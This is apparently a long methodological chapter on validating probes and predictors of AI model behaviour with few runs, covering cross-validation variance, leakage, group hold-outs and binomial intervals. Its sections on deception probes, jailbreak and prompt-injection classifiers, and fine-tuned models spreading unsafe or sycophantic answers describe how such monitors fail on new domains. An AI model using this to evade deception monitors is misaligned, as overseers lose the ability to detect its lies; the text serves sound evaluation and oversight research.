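The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the recorded errors divided by √n. For an accuracy of 80% on 60 runs, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/60), or 5.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 90%. (Exact methods for proportions give slightly different limits.)

This calculation assumes that the 60 errors are independent. Cross-validation breaks that assumption even when the runs themselves are independent, because each run helps to fit the probes that the team tests on other runs. With ten folds, any two probes share 48 of their 54 training runs, so a few unusual runs can push many errors in the same direction. The true variance of the estimate is

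var(ē) = a₁/n + (n/K − 1)a₂/n + (n − n/K)a₃/n

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two errors in different folds. The usual standard error leaves out the last two terms. For the team, a₁ has a weight of only 1/60, whereas a₃ has a weight of 54/60, so even tiny covariances add up. If every pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.017, the true variance would be double the usual estimate and the margin would grow from 10 points to 14.

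The team cannot measure these covariances directly. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of the variance. The spread of scores across folds doesn't provide one either, because the folds share training data.

Bates and colleagues measured the consequences in simulations where they knew the true error. Their opening example had 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The variance estimate was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Multiplying the team's 10 points by 1.6 gives 16, but the factor will differ for other data and fitting methods.

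The table gives more of their results, including those for the nested intervals they propose as a replacement. All the intervals should miss 10% of the time.

| Data and inputs | Cases | Usual interval misses | Nested interval misses | Width of nested interval relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated classes, 20 inputs, best possible error 33% | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated classes, 20 inputs, best possible error 23% | 100 | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
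| Simulated classes, 1,000 inputs | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated classes, 1,000 inputs | 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Crop type from radar images, 174 inputs | 50 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Crime rates in US communities, 99 inputs | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |

The third row repeats the design of the opening example but uses an interval better suited to proportions. That interval still missed the true value 28% of the time. Coverage improves slowly as the number of cases grows relative to the number of inputs. With ordinary linear regression and 20 inputs, the usual intervals still had poor coverage up to about 400 cases.

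### Nested cross-validation for the variance

The method that Bates and colleagues propose is to rehearse cross-validation on part of the data many times and measure how far its estimates are from the error on the rest. For the team's 60 runs, it works as follows:

1. Divide the runs into ten folds and set one fold of six runs aside.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 54 runs to get an estimate of the error.
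3. Fit a probe on all 54 runs and compute its average error on the six.
4. Square the difference between the results of steps 2 and 3.
5. Subtract the sampling variance of the average in step 3, which is the sample variance of the six errors divided by six.
6. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions (Bates and colleagues used 200), and average the results.

Step 5 is necessary because the average over six runs is itself a noisy measurement of the probe's true error. The method depends on an identity between expected values:

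E[(estimate − true error)²] = E[(estimate − held-out average)²] − E[(held-out average − true error)²]

Steps 4 and 5 estimate the two terms on the right, so their difference estimates how far the cross-validation estimate tends to be from the true value. The team multiplies this difference by 9/10, because its real estimate uses 60 runs and the rehearsals used 54. The square root of the product then replaces the usual standard error. The scheme needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation, but the example with 90 cases still took only about ten seconds on a personal computer.

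Small samples make the method unstable. At 80% accuracy, the amount subtracted in step 5 averages about 0.16/6, or 0.027. The team has to estimate a quantity that is probably between 0.003 and 0.007 by subtracting one much larger, noisier number from another, and the result can even be negative. Bates and colleagues therefore restrict the standard error to between the usual value and √K times that value. For the team, this allows a margin anywhere from 10 to 32 points.

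Nested intervals can also be too wide. In the linear regressions by Bates and colleagues, they contained the true error somewhat more often than intended when the samples were very small. In other tests, they contained it less often than intended. On the crime data with 50 cases, they were 2.8 times as wide as the usual intervals and still missed the true error 14% of the time. In simulations by Cai and colleagues with 90 cases, nested intervals meant to contain the true error 95% of the time did so 91% to 94% of the time. A nested interval is generally safer than the usual one, but with 60 runs its exact width is not very reliable.

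Cai and colleagues propose a bootstrap instead. It draws a new sample of cases with replacement, cross-validates on that sample, and repeats this about 400 times to see how much the estimate varies. Each division into training and test cases must keep all copies of a case on the same side, or the predictor would be tested on cases it was trained on. A statistical model then separates the variation between samples from the variation due to random divisions, so 20 divisions per sample are enough. This takes 8,000 fits, compared with 80,000 or more for a plain bootstrap. With 90 cases, 80 of them used in each fit, the 95% intervals covered the average error 93% of the time with ten inputs and 98% with 1,000. The bootstrap also works for AUROC, whereas the scheme by Bates and colleagues works only for scores that are averages over individual cases.

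### Nested cross-validation for tuning

Machine-learning papers often use "nested cross-validation" to mean a different procedure, which deals with choices the team makes while building the probe. Suppose the team is considering 20 configurations that differ in the layer whose activations they use or in regularisation strength. If it cross-validates all 20 and reports the best score, that score is no longer a held-out result.

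The resulting inflation, known as *selection bias*, is easy to calculate when every configuration guesses at random. Each accuracy then has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.25/60), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best configuration should score about 62%. The chance that at least one reaches 65% is roughly one in four. Real configurations resemble one another, which makes the inflation smaller, but the team cannot easily tell how much smaller.

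In nested cross-validation, the team sets aside an outer fold of six runs. It uses an inner cross-validation on the other 54 to compare the 20 configurations, fits the winner on all 54, and tests it once on the six. It repeats this for every outer fold, and the average outer score estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice among 20 configurations. The winner may differ between folds, but if it changes almost every time, the data are probably too few to distinguish the configurations, and the team might as well use the simplest. To build the final probe, the team repeats the selection on all 60 runs.

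The inner loop therefore serves a different purpose in each scheme. In tuning, it chooses a configuration, and the outer loop then estimates accuracy but gives no trustworthy interval. In the scheme by Bates and colleagues, the inner loop estimates the error of a procedure that is already fixed, and comparing that estimate with the error on the outer fold gives a standard error. A team that wants both tuning and a standard error has to repeat the tuning inside every fit of the second scheme. With 20 configurations and five inner folds, each fit becomes 101 fits, for a total of about a million. That is feasible for a small linear probe but not for a predictor that takes minutes to train.

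### How much accuracy comes from noise

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested how much careless validation inflates accuracy by using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 50 random inputs per case and assigned half the cases to each class, so sound validation should have given an accuracy of about 50%. They varied the number of cases from 20 to 1,000, and built and tested models 50 times at each sample size. The models were *support vector machines*, which can draw a curved boundary between classes, and logistic regressions on the ten inputs whose averages differed most between the classes.

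When the researchers selected the inputs and tuned the settings on all the data before cross-validating, accuracy was well above 50%. The inflation was greatest in small samples and still visible at 1,000 cases. When they did both steps inside the cross-validation loop, or kept a separate test set from the start, the results were consistent with 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes.

They also tried moving only one of the two steps outside the loop. With feature selection outside, accuracy was significantly above chance at every sample size for both models. With only tuning outside, it was above chance at 56% of the sample sizes for the support vector machine, but at 2% for the logistic regression. The difference probably reflects how much freedom each step gave the model to fit noise. In further tests with 100 cases, adding random inputs increased the inflation for both models, while adding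 tuning options increased it only for the support vector machine.

Vabalas and colleagues conclude that k-fold cross-validation is biased, but by this they mean cross-validation done after selecting inputs and tuning settings on the full dataset. If a team fixes its inputs and settings in advance, k-fold cross-validation tends to be slightly pessimistic instead, because each model is trained on fewer cases than the final one.

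Probes are especially prone to this problem because they have so many inputs. Suppose a team uses all 60 runs to pick the ten most discriminating activations, then cross-validates a simple linear classifier on those ten. If all the activations are independent noise, a rough calculation gives an apparent accuracy of about 70% when the team chooses from 50 activations and about 90% from 4,096. Cross-validating afterwards does not help, because the team picked those ten for how well they separate the same runs it later tests on.

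Inflated accuracy can also make a useful predictor look perfect. Vabalas and colleagues ran a second experiment in which ten of the 50 inputs differed between the classes. With proper validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from around 700 cases. With selection and tuning outside the loop, accuracy was often 100% in samples of fewer than 60 cases. The gap between the two methods was smaller than with pure noise, so validation errors matter most when the real signal is weak.

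In published results, smaller studies tend to report higher accuracy, as one would expect if such mistakes were common. Vabalas and colleagues examined 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, with a median of 80 participants, and found a correlation of −0.70 between the logarithm of the sample size and the reported accuracy. They also cite a meta-analysis by Varoquaux, which found that smaller brain-imaging studies reported higher accuracy. He warned that sampling noise in such studies is large enough to make confidence intervals essential. Faulty validation is one plausible cause of the pattern. Another is that results vary more in small studies and researchers are more likely to publish the successes. Even with perfect validation and independent errors, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 30 cases, 10 with 60, 8 with 100 and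 2.5 with 1,000.

### Leaks to look for

A *leak* is any route by which information about the test cases reaches the predictor before the test. Selection and tuning are the most common, but someone reviewing a validation should also check for the following:

- The team computed averages, scaling factors or outlier limits on all the runs. Vabalas and colleagues did not test these steps but warn that they can also bias results. For the type of probe that Fayyazi and colleagues used, the correction for how activations vary together must come from the training runs alone.
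- The team set the alarm threshold by looking at the test scores and then reported the detection rate at that threshold.
- The same run, or a lightly reworded copy of it, appears in both the training and the test folds.
- An input contains information from after the event. Activations recorded while the agent writes its tool call may reveal an action that the probe is supposed to forecast.
- Someone looked at the cross-validated score, changed the probe and ran the test again. Each such round adds another configuration to the selection, even if nobody wrote it down.

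Predictors of rates can also benefit from a leak if the team computes the target partly from items the predictor has already seen. This can happen when a team tests a new AI model on a few items and uses those results to predict its overall rate. Suppose the predictor sees 20 of a model's 60 runs and the target is the violation rate over all 60. If every AI model had the same true rate, all the measured differences would be noise, yet copying the rate from the 20 runs would still give an expected correlation of about √(20/60), or 0.58, with the target. Computing the target from only the other 40 runs avoids this leak.

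Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, show how to avoid this leak. They collected 65 language models' answers to 109,564 test items, randomly split the models into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing, and repeated the split 20 times. The predictor estimated each test model's success rates from a small number of its answers. The researchers reserved 128 items from each task for scoring and hid the test models' answers to them from the predictor. They also withheld some tasks entirely. With only 16 answers from a new model, the best method predicted its results on 112 withheld tasks with a mean absolute error below 7 percentage points. None of those 16 answers counted towards the targets, so the predictor could not have achieved this by copying them.

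Shuffling the labels and rerunning everything, starting with the first step that uses them, can reveal leaks. With balanced classes, the accuracy should average about 50% over many shuffles, and an average of 60% would mean that selection or tuning is happening outside the loop. A single shuffle is weak evidence, because accuracy on 60 runs varies so much by chance. Gorriz and colleagues also found that shuffling one small sample can give a distribution that is not centred exactly on 50%. The check can't detect leaks from duplicate runs, because shuffling gives the copies unrelated labels and so removes the advantage of having seen one in training.

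### A procedure for 60 runs

1. Before looking at any results, write down the score, the baselines, the inputs and every configuration to be compared. Keep the list short, because 60 runs cannot distinguish many options.
2. Remove duplicates and check that every input would be available at the moment of prediction. Keep related runs in the same fold.
3. Divide the runs into stratified folds, ten for accuracy or the Brier score and five for AUROC, and save the assignment so that others can reproduce it.
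4. For each outer fold, carry out all scaling, feature selection, tuning and threshold-setting on the training runs only. Use an inner five-fold cross-validation to choose the configuration.
5. Fit the chosen configuration on all the training runs, predict the outer fold once, and save every prediction. Test the baselines on the same folds.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with 20 random divisions and average the scores. Do not treat the results as 1,200 independent tests, because there are still only 60 runs.
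7. Compute the usual interval and treat its width as a minimum. Add a nested or bootstrap interval that repeats the tuning in every fit. If the two differ greatly, report both.
8. Shuffle the labels at least 100 times and repeat the procedure each time, with a single random division per shuffle to save computing time. Investigate any average clearly above chance.
9. Apply the same selection and fitting steps to all 60 runs to produce the final probe. Report the cross-validated score as the expected accuracy of this procedure on similar runs, together with the number of configurations tried.

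## Holding out whole datasets, domains, models and periods

Random folds test only the new-case claim, because every AI model in the test fold also has runs in the training folds. In the earlier example, three models took the unauthorised action in nine in ten runs and the other three in one in ten, so a probe that only identified which model produced a run would still score about 90%.

Suppose the team instead leaves out all ten runs of one model, and the probe predicts the more common label in its training data for any unfamiliar model. If the model left out is violation-prone, the other 50 runs contain 21 violations and 29 harmless runs, so the probe predicts "harmless" and is right on only one of the ten runs. If it is one of the other three, the probe predicts "violation" and is again right only once, so accuracy falls from 90% to 10% whichever model is left out.

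The 10% figure is too low because removing a whole model changes the mix of labels in the training data. If a seventh model were equally likely to be of either kind, the probe would be right half the time on average. The team can avoid this distortion by measuring how well the probe ranks violations above harmless runs within each held-out model, but this requires enough violations and harmless runs from every model. A model with one violation in ten runs provides only nine pairs to compare.

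### Effective sample size

Shared sources also make intervals too narrow, even for a probe that has learned something real, because errors on runs of the same model tend to occur together. Let n be the number of runs, m the number in each group, and ρ the correlation between the errors on two runs in the same group. The variance of the average error is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision, is

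n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 60 runs in six groups of ten with ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 60/3.7, or about 16. At 80% accuracy, this increases the 95% margin of error from 10 percentage points to 19.

Collecting more runs from the same models hardly helps. With 100 runs from each of the six models, the 600 runs would count as about 20 independent runs, and adding more from those models could never raise the total above 6/0.3 = 20. Sixty runs spread over 30 models, two from each, would count as about 46.

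The team has to estimate ρ from its own errors. Suppose the probe makes no mistakes on three of the models and two, four and six mistakes on the others, which is 12 mistakes in 60 runs. Let B be ten times the variance of the six error rates (0.64) and W the average variance of the errors within a model (0.119). The usual estimate is

ρ = (B − W) / (B + 9W)

or 0.31, close to the value assumed above. But six groups give only a rough idea of ρ. A standard approximate 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.76, so the 60 runs could be worth as many as 34 independent ones or as few as eight.

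The formula widens the interval but does not change the estimate. If random folds gave 90% because the probe identified the models, the team would only get a wider interval around the wrong number. To correct the estimate, the team has to hold out whole groups.

### Matching the held-out unit to the claim

The right group to leave out depends on what will be new when someone uses the predictor.

| Intended use | Leave out together | What the test still misses |
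|---|---|---|
| The same agents on the same kind of task | Single runs, along with any near-copies | New agents and new kinds of task |
| A new kind of task | All runs from one dataset or domain | New agents |
| A new AI model | All runs of one model | New developers, if close relatives of the model stay in training |
| A model from a new developer | All models from one developer | Changes over time |
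| The next release | Everything after a cut-off date | Changes larger than those between past releases |

If the new release is a new model that will be used in a new domain, the team should leave out a model and a domain at once. With six models, five domains and two runs for each combination, each test would use the two runs of one model in one domain. The probe would train on the 40 runs that share neither the model nor the domain, and the team would set the other 18 aside. The inner folds used for tuning should leave out models and domains in the same way. If they are random, they will favour configurations that rely on identifying the source of a run, even when the outer folds leave out whole groups.

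### Datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared ordinary cross-validation with leaving out one dataset at a time, for linear probes that used a language model's activations to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as an email, to take over an agent that reads it). These probes classify the input rather than predict what the model will do, but validating them raises the same problem.

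The benchmark had about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical system prompts, leaving 17 groups. Otherwise, holding out one of the two would have kept a very similar dataset in the training data.

The table gives the AUROC for probes on four language models.

| Language model | Five-fold cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 |
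| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the probe misordered one pair in 250 under cross-validation and one in 11 on held-out datasets. Cross-validation also ranked both Qwen probes slightly ahead of the Llama probe, although the Llama probe did much better on held-out datasets. The figures for Gemma and Qwen on held-out datasets may be a little too high, because Fomin chose the layer for those models by its accuracy on the same datasets.

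The official test splits did not reveal how much accuracy would fall on a dataset left out of training. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the test splits of six datasets, because those prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. When Fomin left out a whole dataset, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% in one case, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% in another.

One likely reason for the gap is that six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. Any sign that a prompt comes from the Enron collection of business emails, for example, is also a sign that it is benign. But single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap, since the weighted gap was still 12.5 percentage points across five datasets that contain both classes.

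Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once and each ideally standing for one concept. A classifier fitted to these features gives feature j a weight wⱼ. Fomin refitted it without each dataset i in turn and computed the feature's *retention*:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ without dataset i) / wⱼ

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A low or negative value means its weight depends on one dataset. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts, including 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama classifier. The share of shortcuts rises from 14% with a threshold of 0.3 to 56% with a threshold of 0.7. Six of the 14 features were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they would have passed a simple check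 for usefulness. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

However, removing all 14 shortcuts changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on the held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, but accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing random directions made almost no difference, so the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points, so a team should not expect to repair a probe once it is trained.

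The results also show why effective sample size matters. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's pooled AUROC, which would be right if the 105,000 prompts were independent. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 99.6% across the held-out datasets. Treating the 17 datasets as the sample gives an average accuracy of 81%, plus or minus about 8 points. Accuracy on a single new dataset could differ from that average by much more, since it was below 65% on three of the 17.

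### Kinds of deception

Deception probes lose even more accuracy when tested on a new domain. Natarajan and colleagues trained their standard probe on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. Across ten datasets of deceptive behaviour, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a team with only one of those nine would have reported almost perfect detection.

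More training data helps only if it varies in ways that affect performance. The same researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for 2.5%, so adding facts from more subjects would have made little difference.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds of deception and tested each on all three. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3 27B.

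| Probe trained on | Tested on false answers to factual questions | Tested on role-play deception | Tested on answers that contradict the model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play deception | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Across four sizes of Gemma 3, the probes' AUROC on an unfamiliar kind of deception ranged from 0.15 to 0.87. A probe at 0.15 does worse than chance, ranking the honest answer above the deceptive one 85% of the time. Reversing its output would give 0.85, but nobody could know to do that without labelled examples from the new domain. For the two largest models, Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the new domain, but this did not improve the average.

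Broader training data fixed one kind of failure. Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and sarcasm. Probes trained on plain answers failed on these styles, falling to chance on the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. This is good evidence that training on several styles helps probes handle new ones, but it does not show that training on two kinds of deception would let a probe detect a third.

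Leaving out groups also cannot reveal a fault that all the groups share. In 29% to 41% of the examples that Kumar labelled deceptive in the factual-question dataset, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these examples almost exactly like real lies, which suggests that the probes detect the instruction rather than the lie. Kumar notes that existing benchmarks for deception probes all use system prompts to instruct the model to deceive. A probe could therefore pass a leave-one-dataset-out test on all of them and still miss deception that the model was not instructed to produce.

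### AI models

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied AI models fine-tuned (trained further) on bad behaviour in one domain. A model trained to give dangerous medical advice, for example, may also start to give dangerous advice about home repairs. The researchers used the rate of bad behaviour in the training domain to predict the rate in the new domain, and tested their predictor by leaving out whole models.

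They fine-tuned five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen models and one each from the Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. By varying settings such as the learning rate, they produced versions that had learned the behaviour to different degrees. They then used a language-model judge to measure how often each version's answers in each domain were unsafe or sycophantic (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right).

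The predictor is a straight line, but it relates transformed rates. The *probit* of a rate, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 16% is about −1 and 84% about +1. For each pair of domains, the researchers fitted

Φ⁻¹(rate in new domain) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in training domain)

They first added 0.5 to the number of bad answers and 1 to the total, because the probits of 0% and 100% are infinite. With illustrative values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions is predicted to do so for 31% of repair questions. If the medical rate is 84%, the predicted repair rate is 54%. The transformation keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%, which a straight line through the raw rates would not.

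When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all five models together, R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of domains in their main figure. But these fits included every model they were judged on. The researchers therefore fitted α and β on four models and used those values to predict the fifth model's rates in the new domain. They did this for 18 pairs of domains, which gave 50 tests for unsafe answers and 40 for sycophancy. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. R² was negative in seven of the tests for unsafe answers and in none of those for sycophancy.

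A negative R² may look like a mistake, because a share cannot be less than zero. For a group H that the line was not fitted to, the formula is

R² = 1 − Σ (z − ẑ)² / Σ (z − z̄)²

where z is a measured probit in H, ẑ is its prediction and z̄ is the average of the measured probits in H. The value is negative when the predictions have a larger squared error than z̄ would have had. This cannot happen when least squares fits a line with an intercept to the same data, because a flat line at the average is one of the available fits. On new data, it can. It does not necessarily make the predictor useless, since nobody knows the new model's average in advance.

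R² can also be very negative when the rates barely vary. Suppose, using raw rates, that a new model's five versions give unsafe answers 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% of the time, and every prediction is 3 percentage points too high. The squared errors sum to 45 and the squared deviations from the average sum to 2, so R² is −21.5. If the rates were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the same 3-point errors would give an R² of 0.99.

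The lowest R² that Mukherjee and colleagues report is −6.81, from a test that left out OLMo and predicted unsafe cooking advice after training on extreme sports. The root-mean-square error in that test was 14.3 percentage points, moderately worse than the median of 10.1 for unsafe answers. Sycophancy had a similar median error of 9.9 points but a much higher R², probably more because its rates varied more widely than because the errors were smaller. A team should report the error in percentage points alongside R², since an error of 10 points may be tolerable for a rate near 50% but makes a prediction almost uninformative for a rate near 1%.

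Some of the differences between models are real, though. After training on extreme sports, OLMo's line for medical advice had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. A line fitted to those four would greatly overstate how much OLMo's medical advice worsens as its sports advice does, and this error can't be seen from the pooled R².

A model can seem easier to predict than a new one would be if the training data includes closely related models. To check this, the researchers left out both Qwen models together. The medians hardly changed, at 0.65 for unsafe answers and 0.92 for sycophancy, so related models in the training data do not explain most of the success.

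A new training method can matter more than a new model. All of these tests used model versions whose fine-tuning could change every layer. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the first three layers, the line from medical to repair advice had a slope of 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they fine-tuned only the last three. A developer who switched to training only the last layers would need to test the line again, even on a model in the original data.

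### Periods

Even leaving out a whole model can be too easy a test of a forecast, because the training data may include models released after the one left out, which would not be available for a real forecast. In a *temporal hold-out*, the team fits the predictor on everything up to a cut-off date and tests it on what came later. With six models, the team could predict the fourth from the oldest three, the fifth from the oldest four and the sixth from the other five, which gives only three tests. The regression that Williams and colleagues used to predict GPT-5.4 from three earlier models had only one such test.

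In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran a much larger temporal test, but on benchmark scores rather than rates of misbehaviour. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, about 23% of the possible combinations. Their predictor fills in a missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's difficulty and two hidden factors estimated from the other scores.

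The temporal test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. Each model's scores were predicted using only models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Part of this improvement comes from including the revealed scores in the median with an error of zero. If a model has 30 known scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are zero, and the overall median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. The typical error on scores the predictor had to estimate must therefore be larger than 2.57 points.

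A strict temporal test would also freeze every other choice at the cut-off date. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose their prediction method using all the models, including the 27 they later predicted. They did check one choice, the use of two hidden factors, on a separate split between older and newer models, and the check supported it. The cut-off was also based on models' release dates, so the training data could include an older model's score on a benchmark run after the cut-off. These leaks are probably small, but they would matter more for a team with six models.

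Old data can also become less useful. The same study predicted the newest third of the models from either the oldest or the middle third, with three scores revealed for each new model. Predictions from the middle third were more accurate, so a team should expect a predictor to get worse as its training models age, and should record the time between the training models and each test.

Predicting a new model's behaviour from a few of its own results is an older approach. *100 instances is all you need* tested it in 2024 on single questions, using OpenAI models up to an early-2024 version of GPT-4. The predictions worked well on questions similar to those in the training data and less well on other kinds. Benchmark scores suit this approach because they mostly rise and fall together with general capability. The forbidden actions in Blandfort and Pawar's customer-service test did not follow the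 average of other models at all, so a few results on other tests might be little help in predicting them.

### What five or six groups can show

Suppose the team holds out each of its six models in turn, and the probe's error rates on them are 0%, 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The average accuracy is 80%, but with six values the 95% margin of error is about 27 percentage points. The average also misdescribes five of the six models. The team should report all six results, because anyone applying the probe to a seventh model needs to know that it failed badly on one.

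Six held-out models are better for comparing two methods than for estimating how well either one performs. If the probe and the baseline were equally good and the models were independent, the probe would beat the baseline on all six models with probability 1 in 64. With five models, the probability of winning on all of them would be 1 in 32. But the probe would win on at least five of six models 11% of the time, so a single loss is enough to leave it unclear whether the probe is better.

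Even six successes do not show that the probe will work on nearly every new model. A probe that fails on 39% of all models would still have a 5% chance of passing on six chosen at random. With five models, a probe that fails on 45% would have the same chance. One clear failure, however, is enough to disprove a claim that the probe works on every model.

These calculations treat the six models as a random sample of the models the team cares about. Such samples are almost never random, because evaluators usually choose models that are available and affordable. The five models in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, are all open-weight and have at most 14 billion parameters. Their results are reasonable evidence about another model of that size, but little evidence about a frontier model many times larger.

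## Intervals for error rates and for single predictions

The margins of error so far have all been for averages, such as a probe's accuracy over many runs. Someone acting on a single prediction needs a different interval, one that shows how far that prediction could be from the truth.

Suppose a team's predictor of violation rates is right on average, but its individual errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 25 held-out cases, the team would know the average error to within about 4 points, and with 2,500 cases to within about 0.4. The next prediction could still be 20 points off, because more testing gives a more precise estimate of the average error but doesn't make individual errors smaller. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call uncertainty about a fixed quantity such as a true rate *inference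 uncertainty*, and uncertainty about a future outcome *predictive uncertainty*. A team can check an interval for a future outcome once the outcome occurs, but it can't check an interval for a true rate this way because it never observes the true rate.

### Why the normal approximation fails

If a predictor makes k errors in N independent runs, the usual 95% interval for its true error rate θ is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/N)

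where θ̂ = k/N. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. With few runs, the approximation can be poor. If there are no errors, the interval has zero width, so 30 correct predictions would seem to prove that the predictor never fails. With one, two or three errors in 30 runs, the lower limit is negative. The formula also uses the observed rate to calculate the margin, so a lucky sample with few errors gives both an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

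Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Even with 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

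That figure is an average over all possible rates, and the formula does much worse when errors are rare. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of samples of 100 runs contain no errors and produce an interval from 0% to 0%, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. A simple bootstrap has the same weakness, since resampling 30 correct predictions can never produce an error. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals also fell well short of their nominal coverage in small samples.

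### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta–Bernoulli intervals

The *Wilson interval* contains every rate θ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from θ instead of θ̂. Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives

[θ̂ + z²/2N ± z √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. For k observed errors, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the error rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true error rate, and usually higher, so the interval is often wider than necessary.

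The *Beta–Bernoulli interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for θ before seeing any data. The prior here treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k errors in N runs, the updated distribution, called the *posterior*, is Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1). The interval runs from the posterior's 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th.

The table compares the methods for a probe that misses none of 30 violations and for one that makes 12 errors in 60 runs.

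| 95% interval | No misses in 30 | 12 errors in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 9.9% to 30.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 11.8% to 31.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 11.6% | 10.8% to 32.3% |
| Beta–Bernoulli | 0.1% to 11.2% | 11.9% to 31.8% |

A probe that caught all 30 violations could therefore still miss about one in nine. These intervals are two-sided and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If the team only wants to know how high the miss rate could be, it can put the whole 5% at the upper end. The exact one-sided limit is the rate θ at which 30 violations in a row would be caught only 5% of the time:

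(1 − θ)³⁰ = 0.05

This gives 9.5%. The team should choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before it sees the results.

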